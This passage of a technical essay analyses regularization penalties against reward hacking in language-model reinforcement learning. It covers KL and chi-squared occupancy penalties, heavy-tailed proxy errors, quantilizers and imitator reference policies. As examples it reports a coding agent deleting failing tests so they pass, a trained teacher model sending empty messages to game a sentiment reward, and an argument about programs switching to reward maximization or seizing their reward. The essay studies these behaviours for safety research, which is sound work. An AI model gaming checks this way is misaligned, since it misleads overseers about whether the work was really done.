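which is exactly the weight of step i in the discounted sum. In terms of the horizon inequality, nothing is lost at either of its two steps, because the current text identifies the previous text and token.

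Lemma A.7 holds for KL divergence because logarithms turn products into sums. Chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens. If each token's distribution has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from the reference, regardless of the preceding tokens, the per-token values for a 500-token response sum to 5, but the divergence between the distributions of complete responses is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144.

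Even for KL, the equality holds only for the sum over tokens, but some training methods limit each token separately. They set a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the model from the version that generated the training data. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if each token's KL is at most δ, the KL between the distributions of the text before token t can be as large as (t − 1)δ. A cap of 0.001 per token therefore allows a KL of about 2 after 2,000 tokens.

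*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that changing an early token matters more because it affects all the text that follows. Its method sets limits that depend on a token's position, along with a cumulative budget for the total change across the text so far. These methods aim to keep training stable and don't compare the model with a fixed reference policy, but the arithmetic is the same, and a cumulative budget restores the factor that a separate limit for each token leaves out.

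### Agents that take many turns

Laidlaw and colleagues predict that the two kinds of penalty "will likely diverge" when developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools. Such a model, usually called an agent, sends a command or message and uses the result to decide what to do next. The results can be random or unpredictable, so the environment no longer meets the first condition of Lemma A.7.

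For KL, however, that condition turns out to be unnecessary. Agents usually choose each action based on the full history of the task. If we use this history as the state, its probability is

P(task) × π(first action) × P(first result) × π(second action) × P(second result) × …

Given the history and the action, each result has the same probability under both policies. The P terms therefore cancel in the ratio, leaving a product of action probability ratios, as in text generation. So the occupancy KL still equals the discounted sum of the action-level KLs, however random the environment is. The proof requires each state to record how the agent got there, which a full history always does.

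Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, used this cancellation to train agents from pairs of better and worse attempts at a task. They started with a KL penalty between occupancy measures. The environment's probabilities cancelled, and the resulting training objective contained only the logarithms of action probability ratios, with a weight for each step:

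weight at step t = γᵗ × (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

Here T is the number of steps, counted from 0. With ten steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the first action has weight 1 and the last has weight about 0.06. As T grows, the weight at step t approaches γᵗ, as in Lemma A.7.

Shi and colleagues prefer an occupancy penalty because it should encourage an agent that has made a mistake to return to situations seen in expert demonstrations. This makes sense for a robot that can walk back to a familiar room, but if the state is the full history, the mistake stays in it and the agent can never return to a history the expert visited. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that building each state from the previous one restricts which occupancy measures are possible, so their objective is in general only an approximation.

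*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which Laidlaw and colleagues cite as an example of multi-turn training, also splits a global KL divergence between policies into a separate one at each state. So the prediction is wrong for a KL penalty summed over full histories, but right for an average or a fixed limit per step, which loses more as tasks get longer.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate how quickly the loss can grow. They define occupancy over the histories at the start of each turn and derive a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on an old one. The bound takes the improvement estimated on the old policy's histories and subtracts

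2 × A × T(T + 1) × α²

Here, the agent takes T + 1 turns, A is the most that one choice can change the expected reward, and α is the largest total variation distance between the policies' distributions over complete outputs. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, because a change in one turn also changes the history the agent acts on in every later turn. Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the penalty by 110.

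A fixed limit per token makes this worse. If each token's KL is at most δ, a turn of L tokens can have a KL of up to Lδ. With δ = 0.0001, turns of 1,000 tokens and A = 1, the amount subtracted in Ren and colleagues' formulas can reach 9 for a ten-turn task. The reward in such tasks often lies between 0 and 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Small differences do build up in trained agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It measured how surprising each action was by the negative logarithm of its probability under the original model. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

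Over whole trajectories, however, the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and original models added up to about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts. A typical successful attempt was therefore around 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained model as under the original. For the original model's successful attempts, the figure was 26.

The true contrast is probably smaller than the measured one. The single-action measurements covered only the actions, while the trajectory measurements also included the model's written reasoning, which adds many more tokens. The trajectories were also successes, so the large divergence came with better performance. A summed KL penalty strong enough to prevent that divergence might have prevented the improvement too.

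### When many histories lead to one state

If the reward depends only on the final condition of the environment, we could define the occupancy measure over that condition instead of the full history. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses the full history as the state for the agent's decisions, but gives the reward by testing the environment's final condition. Two agents that leave the same files behind get the same reward, even if they used different commands.

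The two penalties then diverge even for KL. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups an agent's possible responses by the state they lead to and applies the chain rule:

KL between responses = KL between resulting states + average KL between responses that lead to the same state

The last term can't be negative, so the KL between responses is at least as large as the KL between resulting states. The difference can be very large when many responses lead to the same state.

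Suppose a coding agent has 20 turns and gets its proxy reward if all the tests in a project pass. In each turn it runs one of two search commands that do the same thing, and it may also delete the failing tests. We can compare two changes in its behaviour. In the first, its use of one search command falls from 90% of the time to 10%. In the second, its chance of deleting the tests in each turn rises from 0.1% to 1%.

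| Change in behaviour | Action-level KL per turn | KL between full histories | KL between final files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the other search command | 1.76 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Deletes the tests more often | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The second change, the hack, raises the chance that the tests are gone by the end from 2% to 18%. Yet a KL penalty over histories is 125 times as large for the harmless change, a new search command, as for the hack. If the developer makes the penalty weak enough to allow the new command, it will hardly discourage deleting tests. A penalty on the final files applies only to the deletion.

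This makes the choice of state important to the penalty. Theorem 5.1 applies to grouped states only if both the proxy and the true reward depend on nothing else. An agent might fix the code properly but send a customer's data to an outside server along the way. The files would look the same as after honest work, so a penalty on the files alone would miss the leak. Developers need to record everything the true reward depends on, including what the proxy doesn't check, because the proxy can go wrong on whatever it leaves out. They will be tempted to record only what the proxy checks, since that information is already available.

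## How do assumptions about proxy error determine which penalty works?

Theorem 5.1 uses the chi-squared divergence because a correlation limits the proxy's average squared error. A designer who knows something else about the error, such as its largest possible size or its average, needs a different penalty.

Write E for the error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward at a state-action pair. Adding a constant to the proxy doesn't change which policies do best on it, so we can choose the constant that makes the reference policy's average error zero. Then, for any policy,

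true gain = proxy gain − average of E under the new policy

where both gains are improvements over the reference policy. The proxy gain is easy to measure. A guarantee about the true gain therefore needs a ceiling on the last term.

### Four assumptions and four restraints

| What we assume about the error E | Restraint on the new policy | Ceiling on its average error |
|---|---|---|
| E is at most c everywhere, even where the reference policy never goes | None | c |
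| Under the reference policy, the average of exp(tE) is at most M for some t > 0 | KL divergence | (KL + ln M) / t |
| Under the reference policy, the average of E² is at most σ² | Chi-squared divergence | σ × √χ² |
| Under the reference policy, the average overestimate is at most k | Largest likelihood ratio, ρ | ρ × k |

As the assumptions get weaker down the table, the restraints get stronger. In the last row, the overestimate equals E wherever E is positive and is zero elsewhere. The last three rows also require the support condition.

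The first row holds because an average can't exceed the largest value. But a policy can still beat the reference policy on the proxy and lose up to c in true reward, so ruling out any loss requires a penalty here too. If E lies between −c and c, the average error can rise by at most 2c times the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures.

For the second row, multiply each of the reference policy's occupancies by exp(tE), then divide by the average of exp(tE) so that the results add up to 1. The KL divergence from the new policy's occupancy measure to this tilted distribution is

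KL − t × (average of E under the new policy) + ln(average of exp(tE) under the reference policy)

A KL divergence can't be negative, and rearranging gives the ceiling.

The third row follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and Theorem 5.1 applies the same step to a correlated proxy.

For the fourth row, the new policy's average error equals the average of the product of the likelihood ratio and E under the reference policy. The ratio is at most ρ, so the new policy's average error is at most ρ times the reference policy's average overestimate.

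The three restraints are nested:

KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln ρ

A cap on the ratio also limits the chi-squared divergence, and a limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits KL, but neither works in reverse. The first holds because 1 + χ² is the average ratio under the new policy, which can't exceed the largest ratio. The second holds because KL is the average logarithm of the ratio under the new policy, which can't exceed the logarithm of the average ratio.

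### A rare exploit

Suppose the reference policy stumbles on some exploit with probability 1 in 10,000, and training raises this to 1 in 10. Everything else becomes proportionally less likely. Then:

- KL divergence: 0.1 × ln 1,000 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) = 0.69 − 0.09 = 0.60
- Chi-squared divergence: 0.0999²/0.0001 + 0.0999²/0.9999 = 99.8
- Largest likelihood ratio: 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000

Now suppose the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and is zero except on the exploit. The error there must be about 100, because 0.0001 × 100² = 1. The new policy uses the exploit a tenth of the time, so the error adds about 10 to its proxy return without adding any true reward.

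The chi-squared ceiling is √99.8, or 9.99, so it accounts for the whole amount. The average overestimate is 0.01, so the ratio ceiling is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which also accounts for the whole amount.

A KL divergence of 0.6, on the other hand, would keep the error small if the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, ln M would be t²/2, and the best choice of t would give a ceiling of √(2 × 0.6), or about 1.1. The actual figure is nine times larger. The KL formula still holds, but the average of exp(E) for this error is about 3 × 10³⁹, and a designer who knows only the standard deviation cannot find that out.

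Making the exploit rarer shows how each restraint fails when the assumption behind it fails.

| Exploit's probability: reference → new | KL | χ² | Ratio | Added error if its standard deviation is 1 | Added error if its average is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 → 10% | 0.60 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million → 4.2% | 0.60 | 176,000 | 4.2 million | 420 | 42,000 |
| 1 in 100 million → 0.1% | 0.01 | 100 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

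The first two rows have the same KL, but the added error increases from 10 to 420 even though the standard deviation of the proxy error is fixed. The first and third rows have the same chi-squared divergence, which is enough to bound the added error if we know the standard deviation. If we know only the average error, the added error can still increase from 10 to 1,000, and only the ratio increases with it.

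These assumptions are hard to check. A designer who audits 1,000 samples from the reference policy has a 90% chance of missing even the most common of these exploits, and would then measure an error of exactly zero.

### How much a large ratio costs

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference between the two divergences with a plot of what each one charges for a given departure from the reference policy. Let d be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both divergences are then averages under the new policy:

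KL = average of [d + exp(−d) − 1]

χ² = average of [exp(d) + exp(−d) − 2]

Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the −1 and the −2. The average of exp(−d) is the sum of the reference policy's occupancies, which is 1 if the new policy still visits everything the reference policy does, so the printed formulas exceed the divergences by 1 and 2. Omitting the constants doesn't affect training, but including them makes the penalty zero for an unchanged policy.

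| Likelihood ratio | Charge under KL | Charge under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 998 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 999,998 |

In the plot, the large ratios belong to nonsensical answers to a question about why whales migrate. The original model would almost never have written these answers. When the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL penalty roughly doubles, while the chi-squared penalty grows by a factor of 1,000.

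The paper describes chi-squared as the stronger penalty even at a lower coefficient. Raising the KL coefficient to compensate doesn't work well. In the rare-exploit example, the KL coefficient would have to be 167 times the chi-squared coefficient to give the same penalty. But for ratios close to 1, the chi-squared penalty is only about twice the KL penalty, so the larger coefficient would penalize small, ordinary changes about 84 times as much as chi-squared does, and the model would hardly learn anything.

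### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives a guarantee only if the average of exp(tE), where E is the proxy error, is finite for some positive t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved how badly the penalty can fail otherwise.

They call a quantity heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. For a heavy-tailed E, the average of exp(tE) is therefore infinite for every positive t. Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

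The proof raises the probability of outcomes worth more than some large threshold x to c/x, which adds at least about c to the mean. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/x) times the logarithm of 1 over the original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence goes to zero as x rises.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and set c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the probability of exceeding it rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the KL divergence is 0.0003. The average error rises by 15 in both cases. If the error exceeded x with probability exp(−x) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

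A chi-squared penalty works in this case because the divergence grows from 100,000 to 100 million as the threshold rises. But it works only if the error has finite variance. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, its variance is infinite, and with a threshold of a million, a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1 raises the average error by 30. Definition 4.1 excludes errors with infinite variance, since a correlation is defined only when both variances are finite.

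Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. It assumes that each choice of token determines the next state, that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that the reward under the original model is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Under these assumptions, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues stress that the weakness comes from KL itself, so applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities doesn't remove it.

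Their Theorem 2, which corresponds to the second row of the table, covers light-tailed quantities. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the average of such a quantity approaches its value under the reference policy. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy return can go to infinity while the true return stays about the same. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

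Under Definition 4.2 this isn't reward hacking, because the policy has only failed to improve. But if the true reward can be extremely low, as when a parked car holds up everyone behind it for hours, we can apply Theorem 1 to the negated true reward. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can then have a very large loss in true reward.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

For errors that follow a bell curve, the usual RLHF penalty does give a guarantee. Setting t = 1/β in the second row of the table gives

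true gain ≥ (proxy gain − β × KL) − σ²/(2β)

A policy that scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective can therefore lose at most σ²/(2β) in true reward. When the standard deviation σ is 1, this limit is 0.5 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result, Theorem 4. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). These two factors are independent because the true reward and the error are, so the true reward rises as if there were no error.

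To find out which case applies, they tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

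Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama's probability of writing it was about exp(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead choose from roughly the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

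This is decent evidence that heavy tails weren't making a KL penalty fail in those two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered almost none of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also measured the proxy's scores, which Kwa and colleagues point out could in principle be light-tailed even if the error and the true reward are both heavy-tailed, though they don't expect this.

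If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimization should keep helping, but earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it eventually hurts. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn an undeserved high score may also be ones that people dislike. The ceilings in the table hold without independence, since they allow for the worst possible relationship between the error and the true reward. The drawback is that the KL ceiling keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker.

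A developer could avoid heavy tails by clipping extreme proxy scores, which works if those scores are always mistakes. Kwa and colleagues give the counterexample of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping would introduce a new error by removing the agent's incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties for learned rewards

A reward model fitted to the reference policy's behaviour usually meets the assumption in the third row of the table, so the chi-squared penalty is a natural choice for learned rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

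They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the reward it was optimized for must be β × ln w plus a constant for each prompt, where w is the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit the preference data.

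Huang and colleagues replace ln w with w + ln w. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, the term goes from 6.9 to 1,007. The new term comes from penalizing chi-squared and KL together. Chi-squared supplies the protection, while KL keeps every probability above zero, which the method needs in order to read off the reward. (Their chi-squared divergence is half the one used here.)

Under KL alone, the ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's rises exponentially with the reward, and can reach about exp(R/β) if rewards range from 0 to R. Under the combined penalty, it rises roughly linearly, to about 1 + R/β. If R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. An error in the reward model can therefore change the policy's behaviour much more under KL alone.

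Their main theorem compares the trained model with any other policy one might have hoped to match. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

√(C / n)

where n is the number of preference pairs and C is the other policy's coverage coefficient, its average likelihood ratio against the reference policy. This is just 1 + χ². Matching a policy like the one in the rare-exploit example would take about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the reference policy, for which C is 1. DPO's known guarantees depend instead on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, even one that nobody would want to match.

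The theorem covers a narrower kind of error than Definition 4.1 does. It assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward with some random noise. The only errors then come from having too little data, and they shrink as n grows. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more ratings won't help. The constant that the formula leaves out also grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The √C rate requires choosing β to suit the policy being matched. With a fixed β that works for every policy, the shortfall grows in proportion to C.

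### Quantilizers

Quantilizers, in the last row of the table, are the oldest of the three ideas. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in a workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem was a program that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it acts like the reference policy on one of its best days out of ten. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main results. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if the proxy never underestimates the true reward and overestimates it by k on average,

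true return ≥ proxy return − k/q

Taking the top slice gives the highest proxy return possible when no ratio may exceed 1/q, because it assigns the best-scoring actions the full ratio of 1/q until their total probability reaches 1. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. In the rare-exploit example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use the exploit at most once in 1,000 actions, reducing the added error from 10 to 0.1.

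Carey shows that the direction of the error matters. If the proxy can also underestimate by any amount, a small average error is no longer enough for a guarantee, because a huge overestimate on one action can cancel out an equally huge underestimate on another. Only imitating the reference policy then has a guarantee. If the proxy overestimates by at most c but can underestimate freely, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation. This is consistent with the first row of the table, where a bounded error needs no restraint.

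He then tested quantilizers on three tasks, training them by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In one task, a simulated hopping robot is supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, so a robot fully optimized for the proxy falls over. The other two tasks involved a car stuck between two hills and a pinball game in which the player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

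Quantilizers got more true reward than full optimization in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, so the results are weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Pinball, one of the two tasks where imitation did better, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A likely reason is lack of data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations contains only about four.

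### Does the top slice contain good actions?

A quantilizer that is guaranteed to avoid large losses may still gain nothing. Choosing from the top slice is the same as keeping only the samples whose proxy reward passes some threshold, which Kwa and colleagues also analyse. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept samples returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because almost all of those samples passed through a large error. If the error is independent and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, the average true reward rises without limit.

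Independence matters here as well. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard bell curve. The error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, in which case it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. This error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. But a proxy reward above 10 almost always comes from a mediocre true reward plus a large error, so raising the threshold soon stops helping. (The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0. It should be 1, since a true reward near 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than a true reward near 0.)

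### Quantilizing over time

For sequential decisions, the cap has to apply to occupancy measures, for the reasons that Theorem A.5 makes clear. The designer then maximizes

proxy return − k × largest likelihood ratio

over policies. We can no longer just take the top slice of state-action pairs, because the environment limits which occupancy measures are possible. But the proxy return is linear in the occupancy measure, and so are the constraints that the environment and the cap impose. In a small problem, linear programming can therefore find the best policy.

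The bus engine is a convenient case because the depot's log only overestimates, so we can use the raw log without shifting it. Its average overestimate under the crew is 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18. The always-keep program has a largest ratio of 3.64, so its true return must be at least 1.00 − 3.64 × 0.18 = 0.35, which is exactly what it earns. The crew's score is 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48, the highest of any policy, so this penalty leaves maintenance unchanged, as the chi-squared penalty did.

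*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, had already extended quantilizers beyond single decisions. Carey describes its setting as multi-step problems that are ergodic, which roughly means the program can always get back to where it was. The designer must supply the threshold, and the paper leaves open whether a program could adapt it while learning.

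### Penalties as protection against the worst error

Robust reinforcement learning usually trains a policy for the worst case of an uncertain environment. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Derman and colleagues (2021) and Gadot and colleagues (2024), who consider misspecified rewards instead. Liu and colleagues' max-min method does the same for proxies correlated with the true reward. The penalties in this section can also be interpreted this way, because the proxy return minus the penalty equals the true return under the worst error in some set.

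| Penalty | Errors it protects against | Worst error at a pair with likelihood ratio w | Worst error on the rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| β × KL | Average of exp(E/β) is at most 1 | β × ln w | 6.9 (β = 1) |
| σ × √χ² | Average 0, standard deviation σ | σ × (w − 1)/√χ² | 100 (σ = 1) |
| k × largest ratio | Never negative, average k | All of it on the pair with the largest ratio | 100 (k = 0.01) |

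We can check the KL row with the error E = β × ln w. The average of exp(E/β) under the reference policy is then the average of w, which is 1, so this error belongs to the set. Its average under the new policy is β × KL, which is the penalty. The second row of the earlier table shows that no error in the set has a larger average under the new policy.

A designer can use the last column to choose between penalties. With a coefficient of 1, a KL penalty protects against the proxy overrating a response by up to 6.9 when that response has become 1,000 times as likely. With the more typical coefficient of 0.1, the limit is 0.69. If the reward model might overrate a strange response by more than that, the designer needs a larger coefficient or a different penalty.

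The same calculation works for an action-level KL penalty, but the set of errors is different. In every state, the average of exp(E/β) over the reference policy's actions must be at most 1. The proxy's error can therefore vary between actions, but the proxy cannot overrate every action in a state. In the four-state example behind Theorem A.5, the proxy overrates every action in the last state by 2, so the error is outside the set that the penalty protects against.

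## What must be true of the reference policy?

The guarantee in Theorem 5.1 compares a new policy with the reference policy, using a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour. It therefore does not cover actions the reference policy never takes, and it is of little use if the reference policy performs badly. The designer also has to know the correlation, which depends on a true reward that the learner never observes.

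### Behaviour the reference policy has never tried

Suppose a supplier offers the bus depot a cheap overhaul that makes a worn engine good again. The crew has never done one, so the likelihood ratio for an overhaul has zero in its denominator and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. However well overhauls work, no program that uses them can get a guarantee.

Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. A better formula therefore wouldn't help. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that if the only way to improve is to visit a new state-action pair, the bound can't rise above zero.

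One way to handle unfamiliar pairs is to assume a lowest possible reward for them. In the tomato grid, Liu and colleagues calculate the worst case on familiar pairs, then add the assumed minimum reward times the share of time spent on unfamiliar ones. With r set to 0.4, their max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time on unfamiliar pairs. A policy trained with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues built to maximize the proxy return minus an occupancy penalty, spent about 0.15%. If the minimum is 1,000 standard deviations below average, these visits lower the worst-case reward by 0.01 and 1.5 standard deviations respectively. The designer has to get that minimum from a source other than the correlation.

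Behaviour that the reference policy shows only rarely is hard to certify too. Suppose the proxy scores some good behaviour 5 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The reference policy spends a share p of its time on it, and the new policy does it more often and everything else proportionally less. The correlation between the likelihood ratio and the proxy is then 5 × √(p/(1 − p)), so either formula from earlier certifies the change only if

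r > √(1 − 25p/(1 − p))

| Reference policy's share of time on the behaviour | Correlation r needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.987 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9987 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99999 |

The new policy's own share cancels out, so making the change smaller doesn't help.

A language model gives every token some probability, so it always technically meets the support condition. But the ratios can be enormous. Under the command-line agent that Zhu and colleagues studied, a typical successful attempt was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as under the original model, and no realistic correlation would be high enough for the guarantee to cover such a change. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the reference policy is already capable and training only has to make its better behaviour more frequent.

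The depot could widen its reference policy by having the crew overhaul one worn engine in twenty. The divergence would then be finite, but the correlation would also change because it would now include overhauls. Someone would have to find out the true reward of overhauling an engine, so people would have to try the new behaviour before they could use the theorem to justify it.

### How good is the reference policy?

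If the reference policy is nearly optimal, missing out on new behaviour loses little true return. By Corollary A.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, discussed earlier, if the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best possible true return, so is any policy with a bound of at least zero. The best possible return is taken over all policies, including those that do things the reference policy never does.

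The depot's original crew is a good reference policy because its ε is 0.08, which means that any program with a non-negative bound is within 0.08 standard deviations of the best maintenance policy. For the wasteful crew, which replaces nine engines in ten regardless of condition, ε is 2.0.

The wasteful crew also shows that a certificate can mean little when the reference policy is bad. Under this crew's occupancy measure, the log's correlation with the true reward is 0.99, and Theorem 5.1 certifies that the always-keep program improves on the crew by at least 1.57 standard deviations. The certificate is correct, since the actual improvement is 1.58. But the same program was reward hacking against the original crew, and it runs every engine until it fails.

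The corollary partly answers the problem of new behaviour, since it is reassuring only if the designer already has a policy close to the best. It also needs a value for ε, which no one can calculate without the true reward, so in practice someone has to judge that the reference policy is good enough.

### When the reference policy is a copy

People usually make that judgement about a person, such as a careful driver or a good writer, but the reference policy in training is often a model that imitates the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a program that stays close to the imitator may not stay close to the person.

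Their first result is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose a driver never runs red lights, and a model trained on the driver's behaviour runs 1% of them. The KL divergence from the driver to the model is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A new policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model, but its KL divergence to the driver is infinite, because it sometimes runs red lights and the driver never does. Training an imitator reduces the divergence from the driver to the model. That divergence heavily penalizes failing to predict what the driver did, but hardly penalizes putting a little extra probability on what the driver wouldn't do.

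Theorem 5.1 still holds if we treat the imitator as the reference policy, but then the correlation must be measured on the imitator's behaviour. Suppose the imitator accidentally uses an exploit once in 10,000 steps, the driver never uses it, and the proxy overrates it by 100 standard deviations of the true reward. If the proxy is otherwise perfect, its correlation with the true reward is 1 on the driver's record and about 0.71 on the imitator's. A designer who used the driver's record would conclude that no penalty was needed.

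Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. They show that this imitator allows reward-maximizing behaviour whenever something new happens.

The proof pairs each explanation with a modified version that predicts the same actions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that the demonstrator will start maximizing reward. The modified version needs only slightly more code: a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number used to search for a good enough policy, and a few lines to connect them. If this adds Δ bits, the imitator gives the modified version at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The demonstrations can't change this ratio, because both versions predicted them equally well.

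When the event occurs, a program can therefore switch to maximizing reward with a total KL divergence of roughly Δ bits, however long it then runs. If Δ is 100 bits, the total is about 69 nats (the natural-log units used so far), or an average of 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. A limit on lifetime KL divergence must be below this total to prevent the switch.

More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

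No one can build the ideal imitator, so the theorem doesn't directly describe any real model. The theorem also matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, which the authors assume is true of advanced programs that could seize control of their own reward.

A chi-squared penalty discourages the switch far more strongly than a KL penalty, since the chi-squared divergence can be as large as 2^Δ where KL is about Δ. But it discourages useful behaviour just as strongly if that behaviour is equally unlikely under the imitator, regardless of whether the demonstrator would have approved of either.

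### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and they used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write the teacher's. The reward was a small sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The reference policy was Mixtral without this reinforcement learning.

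The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty. It was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They instead built a policy that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the 256-token limit. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, because once both sides were silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy but didn't have enough budget to follow it completely.

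Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained policy is further from the human data than from the model of that data, as the theory predicts.

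When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, empty turns were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token was lower. A low KL per token is therefore poor evidence that a model still behaves like its reference.

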